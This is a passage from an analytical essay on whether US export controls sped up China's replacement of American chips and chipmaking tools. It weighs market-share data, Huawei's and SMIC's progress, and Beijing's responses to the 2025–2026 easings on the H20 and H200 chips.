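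FDD's case has a similar problem with dates. It says that the controls began to take shape only after 2019, which leaves out ZTE. It quotes Made in China 2025 and the 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans as proof that China's drive came first. The first two predate the bans, but China wrote the 14th, which covers 2021 to 2025, after Washington had cut off ZTE, listed Huawei and blocked Huawei's foreign-made chips. The differences between the two Five-Year Plans also count against FDD's conclusion. The passage from the 13th vaguely mentions cultivating chip "industrial systems", while the one from the 14th names design tools, key equipment and high-purity materials, which China was afraid of losing. Made in China 2025 had already mentioned design tools, so the contrast is not clean. Still, documents from before the bans can show only that China had an ambition of its own, not that the ambition stayed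 the same size afterward.

Koren and colleagues' claim would matter most if true, but they support it with the fewest figures. They don't show spending over time before and after the controls, and their main example is the 2025 episode over chip-design software. An "unprecedented pace" would also fit a trend that was already rising, since every year of such a trend sets a record.

Chinese commentary does not settle the question either. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, report that Chinese analysts expect their country to stay on course even if Washington eased the controls, which seems to support FDD. The same authors also quote a Chinese slogan about the controls, "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration", which seems to support Koren and colleagues. Both claims would help persuade Washington that its controls are futile, and Duchâtel warns that doubts are meant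 to be hidden from foreigners.

The two sides are partly talking about different groups. FDD quotes the central government, which wanted substitutes from 2006 onwards and whose main fund grew at five-year intervals. Koren and colleagues are talking about the companies and institutes that had to use those substitutes, and CSET's reading of the chokepoint articles suggests that many of them had been slow to adopt them. A ban could leave the government's plans much as they were and still transform the behaviour of firms that prefer American chips, because they could no longer buy them. If so, most of China's reaction would appear in what Chinese firms bought rather than in the state's chip budget.

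## Replacing American chips and chipmaking tools

Before Washington tightened its restrictions, China's leading chipmakers preferred American machines and gave Chinese toolmakers few chances, StratNews Global recounts. This was reasonable, because one unreliable machine can spoil weeks of a factory's output. But toolmakers find many of a machine's faults by watching it run in a customer's factory, so a toolmaker without customers struggles to make machines good enough to sell.

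Decades of official pressure to buy Chinese chips had brought disappointing results, as Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The state could fund the design of Chinese chipmaking machines, but it could not create demand for them among factory managers.

### How a ban creates customers

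When a foreign ban cuts off better American machines, a Chinese factory manager may have to choose between a worse Chinese machine and none at all. Chinese toolmakers therefore gain customers, along with the test data they lacked. Sales pay for a better version, which the next customer is less reluctant to try. Designers of AI chips benefit in a similar way. According to Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, a brokerage report on China's AI chips, the controls gave them a unique opportunity because they do not have to compete with the most advanced foreign products.

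Fear of a ban can be enough to make a Chinese company replace its American suppliers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, began removing American suppliers in 2019, a year after the ZTE ban. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and the company formed partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the equipment industry by Gregory Allen.

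During 2025, Chinese officials also began telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in any new production line must be Chinese, according to SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with ‘50% rule’ imposed on local chipmakers* (2025). Beijing never published the rule. Companies prove compliance by showing their purchase tenders when they apply to build, GDN Online reported. Officials allow more leeway for advanced lines, where Chinese tools are scarce, according to Infrastructure Brief.

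The government also presses buyers of finished chips to choose Chinese ones. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The government also subsidises energy for data centres that use Chinese chips, which consume more power, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*. A plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years reserves at least 80 percent of the core technology for Chinese suppliers, Fortune (2026) reported.

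China mostly introduced these rules after Chinese suppliers had products to sell. In 2018, a requirement that half of a factory's tools be Chinese would probably have stopped China from building advanced factories. The rules also make later market shares harder to interpret, because a factory that buys Chinese machines to get its building permit may still prefer American ones.

Chinese chipmaking tools show some signs of better quality. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, is testing its etching machines on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, the most advanced that SMIC runs at scale. CSET reports that China's share of the world market for machines that polish silicon wafers flat rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, but notes that these machines are simpler than most others in a chip factory.

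### Huawei from the Entity List to the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei went through the whole process in about four years. In late 2018, only Huawei and Apple sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Both designed their own chips and had TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, make them.

After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company replaced many American chips with its own designs, which were still made abroad with American tools and software. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that American suppliers were losing sales mainly because of these replacements rather than the ban itself. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort" when he extended the foreign direct product rule to its chips in May 2020. In this case Washington was also reacting to China, since the new control targeted the substitutes Huawei had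 found after the first one.

The May rule left gaps that Huawei used to build an enormous stockpile before Washington closed them in August. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 percent in 2021. Early in 2023, the company hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from the 240 million it sold in 2019.

On 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. The phone ran on a 7-nanometre chip that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made. Chinese state media presented it as proof that the sanctions had failed.

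SMIC's 7-nanometre chipmaking is poor evidence of a reaction to the October 2022 controls, although people often cite it. SMIC had been working on the process since early 2020 at the latest, and by July 2022 it was selling relatively simple 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency. The timing fits the measures of 2019 and 2020 better, but SMIC also had commercial reasons to want a 7-nanometre process.

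The phone also depended heavily on American technology. Huawei had replaced its Taiwanese chip manufacturer with a Chinese one, SMIC, which used American machines. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved licences for nearly $42 billion in sales to SMIC. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. Huawei probably designed the chip with pirated American software.

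By then Huawei was also organising other companies. In March 2023 the government reportedly put it at the centre of a new programme for self-reliance in chips, along with SMIC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC. CSIS describes Huawei as effectively the group's leader, with a privileged position to influence policy. Huawei has also set up toolmaking subsidiaries, whose spending does not appear in public accounts. Figures for the listed toolmakers therefore leave out part of the Chinese effort, and probably a part that responded strongly to American pressure.

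### How fast the Chinese share of AI chips has grown

No consistent series of market shares covers the period from before October 2022 to the present, so any comparison has to combine figures from firms that may count differently. Huawei had about 10 percent of China's market for AI accelerator cards in 2022 and slightly less in the first half of 2023, according to ALLPCB, an electronics website. If that is right, the first nine months of the controls did not increase Huawei's share. Nvidia was still selling the A800 and H800 then, so most Chinese buyers had not lost their supplier.

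Chinese makers' combined share grew quickly after that. Bernstein put it at 17 percent for 2023. For 2025, the research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards out of about 4 million, or 41 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That is a gain of about 12 percentage points a year.

TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) projected that Chinese companies would hold about 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, and IDC's figures for the first half of the year support this. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that the five largest Chinese makers had a combined 47 percent, before counting the smaller ones. Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* cites a Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would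 fall to 8 percent in 2026, which looks much too low so far.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 28 percent in the first half of 2026, and more than half of that gain came from Nvidia's decline. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in China in those six months, down 44 percent from about 1.2 million a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. If Nvidia had shipped as many cards as a year earlier and Huawei's shipments had been the same, Huawei's share would have been about 23 percent. American rules caused some of that decline, but Beijing was also discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

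A single licensing decision can also change the share. When Nvidia's H20 returned to the Chinese market in 2025, TrendForce raised its estimate of the foreign share for that year from 42 to 49 percent, although Chinese firms' ability to make chips had not changed.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected Huawei alone to make 300,000 to 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 800,000, a deliberately aggressive figure. IDC later counted 812,000.

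Some of Huawei's growth in AI chips may come from evading American export controls rather than from replacing foreign manufacturing. In 2023 and 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into Huawei's AI chips. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so that was enough for well over a million chips.

### How fast the Chinese share of chipmaking tools has grown

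Chinese-made tools rose from 8 percent of China's chipmaking equipment market in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025, according to Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, which comes closest to a comparison over the whole period. It projects 39 percent by 2030. The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives a higher figure of 35 percent for 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024, as cited in van Gerven's (2026) *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

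The association's 35 percent figure covers equipment in general, whereas the 30 percent target that Allen quotes from the 2015 roadmap was for equipment that makes 20- to 14-nanometre chips. The figure therefore doesn't show that China met that target, although reports such as TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) said China had beaten its target of 30 percent. Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains probably come from machines for older kinds of chip.

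The table compares the average gains. Its last row combines the IC Insights estimate for 2020 with Shivakumar and colleagues' figure of about 30 percent for 2025.

| Chinese share of | Source | Earlier | Later | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Yole Group | 8% (2021) | 23.2% (2025) | 3.8 points |
| Chipmaking tools | Industry association | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) | 10 points |
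| AI chips | Bernstein, then IDC | 17% (2023) | 41% (2025) | 12 points |
| All chips | IC Insights, then CSIS | 16% (2020) | 30% (2025) | 2.8 points |

Washington tightly controls AI chips, but Chinese companies can still buy most chips freely. The Chinese share of AI chips has grown about four times as fast as the Chinese share of chips in general, as we would expect if the controls were driving substitution. The comparison is rough, because AI chips are a young market in which shares move quickly anyway.

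Whether substitution in tools sped up after the controls depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage rate. If Chinese toolmakers had no sales in 2014, when China's current chip policy began, their share rose by a little over one point a year to reach 8 percent in 2021, and it has risen more than three times as fast since. Measured as a percentage rate, Yole's figures amount to growth of about 30 percent a year since 2021. If the share was about 1.2 percent in 2014, it was already growing at about that rate before 2021, so the growth rate did not change.

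The gains also seem to have come late. Allen puts the Chinese share at only 9.6 percent in 2023, though he notes that Bernstein estimated 15 percent. If we combine the 9.6 percent figure with Yole's numbers, the share rose by less than one percentage point a year from 2021 to 2023 and by almost seven a year from 2023 to 2025. This pattern could reflect a slow reaction to the October 2022 controls, since new machines take years to test, the purchase rule of 2025, or both.

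The end of a stockpiling rush may also explain part of the 2025 jump in Chinese toolmakers' share. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls and hurried to buy foreign machines while they could. Chinese revenue at the three largest American toolmakers grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In 2024 the Dutch company ASML sold China most of its immersion lithography systems, the most advanced machines it could still sell there, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Such a rush lowers Chinese toolmakers' share while it lasts and raises it afterwards, when factories have all the foreign machines they can use.

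### Where substitution breaks down

Chinese chipmakers still have technical problems that customers and money have not solved. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with an older kind of lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto silicon. SMIC therefore has to expose the finest layers several times, which raises costs and causes defects that lower the yield, the fraction of chips that work. DIGITIMES expects Chinese firms to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. It expects those chips to make up only about 13 percent of the world market, partly because of low yields.

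High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running, is another obstacle. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for about 750,000 of its two-die chips, but that a shortage of this memory would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. IDC's count was higher, so the estimate may have been too low, or the two firms may have counted different products. MERICS reports that Chinese memory makers are considering substituting large quantities of a cheaper, slower memory.

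Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. A company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Chinese developers have used open software more around the times of American controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied publicly available code for language models in order to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per China-linked project and 0.012 per US-linked project. The difference is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the policies caused the increase.

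Software matters less for running a finished model than for training a new one, and Chinese chips have made more progress in running models. A Chinese analyst says in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many such tasks. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had more than half of the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

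Meituan, a delivery company, and China Telecom, a state-owned operator, are exceptions. Both trained large models on Chinese chips in 2026. China Telecom's choice is weak evidence of the chips' quality, because the ministry had told operators to get rid of foreign ones. Meituan's is better evidence, because it is a private company.

McGuire argues that China is falling further behind. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and under the two companies' own plans it would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even on McGuire's aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but his comparison of chip quality relies on Huawei's own announcements. China can therefore replace American chips rapidly at home and still lose ground to the United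 States in total computing power.

### The secret lithography programme

The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML is the only company that sells the machines. It was ready to ship them to SMIC in China when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sale. Allen dates this to July 2019.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, and described the effort as China's "Manhattan Project". Former ASML engineers reportedly built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using second-hand parts from older ASML machines. According to Reuters, the machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and Huawei was coordinating the companies and institutes involved.

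Reuters called the prototype the culmination of a six-year government initiative, so the work began in about 2019. That is too early for it to have been a response to the October 2022 controls or ChatGPT, but it fits well with the lost Dutch sale and Huawei's addition to the Entity List. However, the 2015 roadmap, written before ASML was told to refuse Chinese orders, had already called for China to produce its own EUV machines before 2030. China had therefore set the goal itself, and the American move probably turned a distant target into a crash programme.

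China has also made progress with the older deep ultraviolet machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing an immersion version, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. In 2025, Chinese state-linked bodies placed a record 421 orders for lithography equipment and components, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan, far less than the price of an advanced lithography machine, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

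### The case that the controls changed little

In his study of the equipment industry, Allen makes the most careful case against crediting American controls with China's switch to domestic tools. He starts from the 2015 roadmap, which set market-share targets for Chinese toolmakers years before the ZTE ban. The state also funded toolmakers early, giving AMEC money through the Big Fund in 2015 and Naura $1.3 billion in 2021.

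Allen looks at research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, which grew extremely fast from 2015 but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. He suggests that the industry could hardly absorb more money by then, and that the new rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and advice.

One argument is that access to foreign tools helps China catch up. Foreign toolmakers train their Chinese customers, help them plan factories and have sometimes done contract research for them. Tesla's Shanghai factory similarly helped Chinese makers of car parts, many of which now supply Tesla's competitors. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without American export controls to spur it on. A Bernstein review of China's 2015 targets found that progress depended mainly on how complex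 each technology was.

Allen concludes that no American policy could persuade China to give up replacing foreign tools. He compares the situation to selling China nuclear submarines, which it would gladly buy and copy while continuing to build its own. The comparison fits the government but not the chipmakers, which had largely ignored Chinese tools despite official targets. Allen himself accepts that the controls from 2018 onwards made both the government and companies want Chinese tools more. His evidence counts mainly against the claim that this led to faster progress.

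Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls did produce it, by turning Chinese customers toward Chinese suppliers. Recent market shares support their argument, and Allen's study appeared too early to include those figures. But some of their evidence is weak. They cite a 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 as following the controls, but the October rules came out more than nine months into that year.

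### Separating the controls from subsidies, the AI boom and fear

Investors have moved in the same direction as buyers. Morgan Stanley analysed 229 companies that listed on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on chokepoint technologies rose from fewer than one in ten listings in 2022 to around one in five in 2026, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. The share that contributed to self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41 to about 60 percent.

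The data can't confirm TechRadar's headline, which credits the American controls. The data begin in 2022, only about nine months before the October rules, which is too short a period to show an earlier trend. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, and they favour those that serve national priorities. Moore Threads, an AI chip designer that listed in December 2025, was founded in 2020, when Nvidia could still sell its best chips in China.

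The AI boom would have helped many of these companies anyway. Moore Threads' revenue grew by 147 percent in the first half of 2026. In Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), an economist attributes the demand for Chinese AI chips both to firms turning to domestic suppliers and to the growing need for computing power. Changxin's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times what it had been a year earlier. Its president credited new capacity and higher memory prices during a worldwide shortage, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026).

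Market shares control for the boom in demand a little better than revenue does, because a boom raises Nvidia's sales too. Suppliers shipped a total of about 2 million AI cards in China in the first half of 2026, the same as in an average half of 2025, so market growth cannot explain the Chinese makers' gains. They were taking over sales that Nvidia had lost. But market shares don't separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies and purchase rules, because all of them push buyers towards Chinese products at the same time.

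The effect of fear of future controls is even harder to isolate. It led YMTC to drop American suppliers in 2019, which raised the Chinese share, but a few years later it led other chipmakers to stockpile American machines, which lowered it.

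## What China did when Washington eased its chip controls

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Washington relaxed its rules on chip-design software and on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200. Chinese companies were keen to buy the chips, but Beijing mostly stopped them. This does not fit a simple pattern of action and reaction, in which controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers and easing the controls lets some of them return to American ones.

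### Five weeks without design software

Engineers need specialised software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of what Chinese firms use. At the end of May 2025, BIS told the three companies they needed a licence to sell the software to China. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, as part of a truce that also covered Chinese minerals.

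This was the most complete of the three easings, because sales resumed on the old terms, with no fee and no limit on quantity. Yet CSIS found that Beijing's sense of urgency outlasted the ban. Without spending figures, it is hard to say how much of the money Beijing moved to Chinese software suppliers was new, since design tools had been a priority for China since 2015.

The scare may have lasted longer because it involved software. A factory that has bought an American machine keeps it after a ban, so stockpiling helps. But design software needs regular updates and renewed licences, and a Chinese supplier is about the only protection against losing them.

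### The H20: banned, allowed and refused

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, and China bought it in large quantities. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's earnings from the chip at $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Demand rose again in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models nearly as good as the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Three of China's largest internet companies, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, rushed to buy H20s to run them. In April BIS started requiring a licence for the chip, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the Commerce Department said it would grant licences after all, and in August the government settled on taking 15 percent of the proceeds in return.

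China responded within weeks. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services and generative AI, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a back door that would let someone track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The worry had some basis, because American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. But Chinese companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, and the CAC raised the matter publicly only after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell more. Officials then told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it.

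Nvidia sold almost no H20s after the reversal. Brookings says it sold none, but Nvidia recorded about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, less than 2 percent of an average quarter in 2024.

Chinese officials took further measures that autumn. In September, the Financial Times reported, the CAC told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In October the same newspaper reported that customs officers at major ports were checking shipments for Nvidia chips. In November Reuters reported that new data centres built with state money had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones they had installed.

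If Chinese effort worked as a pure ratchet, it would have stayed level when Washington eased its controls. Beijing put up new barriers as the Americans took theirs down, but most of these are better evidence of steady effort than of rising effort. The American ban had kept the H20 out of China, which helped Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. Once Washington lifted the ban, Beijing needed a barrier of its own to give them the same protection. The rule for state-funded data centres is an exception because it went further than the American ban, which had never made anyone remove a chip.

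### The H200: approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more capable than the H20 but less capable than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. From January 2026 BIS reviewed applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The chips come from Taiwan but had to pass through the United States so that the US government could charge a 25 percent tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

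The applications covered 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS gave these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 and that its records mark them "Approved, not shipped".

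By then Beijing was the obstacle. In January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country. In May The Washington Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had testified that nobody had completed a sale. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy the chips because they wanted to develop their own.

In July Chinese officials partly relented, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, Feng reported in *Game-changer?* (2026). The following week Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal",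 according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). This suggests that Beijing cared more about where Chinese companies used American chips than whether they used them. Chips in foreign data centres could train Chinese models without taking much of the home market from Huawei.

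In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That month Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

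At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved. That total is plausible because it equals eight deliveries of 10,000, and Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

### Chinese companies wanted the chips

Trump's remark that China "chose not to" buy leaves out a disagreement inside China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both named the lack of Nvidia chips as a limit on Chinese AI. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established project to Huawei's chips could add at least 50 percent to its time and cost. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also have a commercial worry, because switching to Huawei's chips would make them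 depend on a rival in cloud computing and AI models.

Chinese companies have also worked hard to get American chips by other routes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China. Legal purchases made up 18 percent of the total, smuggling 22 percent and rented capacity in foreign data centres 23 percent. Beijing's import restrictions therefore applied to the smallest of the three channels. The New York Times has reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, spent at least two years helping companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If so, the ministry was helping companies get the kind of chips that other parts of the government were telling them not to buy.

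Jianli Yang and Jeanette Tong see Beijing's block on Nvidia as industrial policy that takes away companies' freedom to choose, and they appear to be right. Chinese companies wanted the H200 in large numbers once it became legal, so their part of the reaction to American controls was mostly reversible. Companies that had learned to use Chinese AI chips did not stick with them on any large scale, though that habit had been one reason to expect the reaction to last. The lasting part came from the ministries, which did not reverse course when Washington eased its controls.

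### Why Beijing refused

Jeff M. Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, offers one explanation in "Why China Wants to Push Out Nvidia—Just Not Yet" (3 December 2026). He argues that Beijing wants to be rid of Nvidia eventually but needs its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). Beijing has therefore kept the home market largely for Huawei, especially for running finished models, while companies get Nvidia chips for training through small legal imports, foreign data centres and smuggling. Smith cites an industry estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026, and notes that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet Chinese demand.

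Smith points to the American rule of November 2026 that restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Beijing condemned it the next day as economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. That would be odd if Beijing simply wanted to be rid of American chips, but it is weak evidence because governments protest about most sanctions. The companies' reaction is more informative. Tencent's president said the rule could delay the training of the company's next models.

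Brookings, a centrist think tank, published a different interpretation in June 2026. It argues that Beijing will accept somewhat worse AI models today to get world-class chips later, and that Beijing expects Washington to withdraw any chip that Chinese companies come to rely on. It adds that Chinese companies can work around the chip shortage through better design, and that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

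Brookings supports the point about patience with the example of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the Chinese company UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024. Washington had no export controls on payment cards for China to react to. China may have kept Nvidia out for the same reason, in which case the refusal belongs in g, the term in Richardson's equation that does not depend on the rival.

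Brookings also said that American companies had "exactly zero" of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the several hundred thousand cards that Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Few of those can have been licensed H200s, so the rest must have been other models or arrived by other routes. Three weeks after Brookings published, Beijing began to let some H200s in.

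Smith's later account fits the record better. Chinese analysts saw the July approvals in much the same way, though they presumably don't share Smith's wish for Washington to close the remaining routes. They told Feng that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease" a shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

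Experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made the more familiar argument that American pressure could speed up the move to Chinese chips. That may be true, but Beijing was also forcing the move in late 2025, when American pressure was falling.

### A ratchet, or an easing that nobody trusted

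China's effort rose when Washington tightened its controls and did not fall when Washington eased them, which fits the definition of a ratchet. But the easings were unusual, and Beijing had other reasons to respond as it did.

Washington could reverse the easing. It had allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within about two years, so Chinese planners had little reason to expect the H200 to be treated differently. Events in November 2026 would have confirmed their doubts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records and objected that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies, and Washington restricted the use of foreign data centres.

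This record doesn't show whether Chinese effort works as a ratchet, rising when controls tighten and staying up when they ease, or whether China simply doesn't trust the easing to last. A lasting and credible easing would lower the effort if the problem is distrust, but would hardly lower it under a ratchet.

The easings were also narrow. Washington kept its controls on chipmaking equipment, so Chinese toolmakers and the programme to build a Chinese lithography machine had no reason to slow down.

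The quality of the chips explains less of China's response. If the H20 and H200 had been too weak to be worth buying, Chinese companies would have declined them without instructions from the CAC. Quality may still have influenced the ministries' decisions, since a weaker chip helps Chinese AI less but may hurt Huawei's sales nearly as much. Beijing refused the H20 almost entirely and later admitted some of the stronger H200, but demand for computing power had also grown by then.

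American officials gave Beijing a further reason to refuse the chips. In July 2025, Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks later, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found the remark insulting and had moved against the H20 partly because of it. Just Security doubts that chip sales could create a lasting addiction, but Beijing seems to have taken the danger seriously.

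If China refused the chips because Lutnick had said the sale was meant to make it dependent on American technology, it was still reacting to Washington. It would have seen the sale as another American move against it, not as an easing, and refused in order to block that dependence. Both the timing and the content of its response would then fit an action-reaction dynamic.

Beijing has not disclosed its motives, but some explanations fit more of the episodes than others. Distrust fits all three, including the design software, which Washington allowed back without a fee or any talk of addiction. The American aim of making China dependent fits the H20 best. Neither explains why Beijing relented in July 2026, when American policy on the H200 had not changed for six months. China's shortage of computing power explains that better, which suggests that Chinese needs set the timing more than American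 conduct did.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of how China responds to lasting easing would take years. A country that adjusts its effort at a rate of a = 0.2 per year makes only 18 percent of the eventual change in the first year and 63 percent within five years. The H200 was on offer for less than a year before Nvidia stopped shipping it, so even a strong response could have been too small to see by then.

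The easing would also have to cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips and be hard to reverse, for example because Congress had written it into law. American officials would have to stop describing it as a way to keep China dependent. It would help if some comparable technology stayed under export controls, so that researchers could compare Chinese spending on substitutes for that technology with spending on substitutes for the eased ones.

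State funding for substitutes, the rule that half of the equipment in new production lines must be Chinese, and toolmakers' research budgets are the better measures of whether the easing changed China's chip effort. Nvidia's sales are the wrong measure because Beijing can raise or cut its chip subsidies whether or not it lets Nvidia in.

Washington has also held back some new restrictions. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Reuters reported that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker Changxin and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions. During that gap China adopted a Five-Year Plan in which it promised "unconventional measures" for chips. But drafting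 had begun before the gap, and in May 2026 Washington tightened its licensing of AI chips for Chinese companies abroad, so this period doesn't clearly show how China responds to American restraint either.

### Selling chips is different from slowing down

In each of these easings, the United States offered to sell China more computing power while its own laboratories carried on as before. In Richardson's terms, selling chips lowers both the pressure on China (y) and the drag of cost (a), whereas an American slowdown would lower only y.

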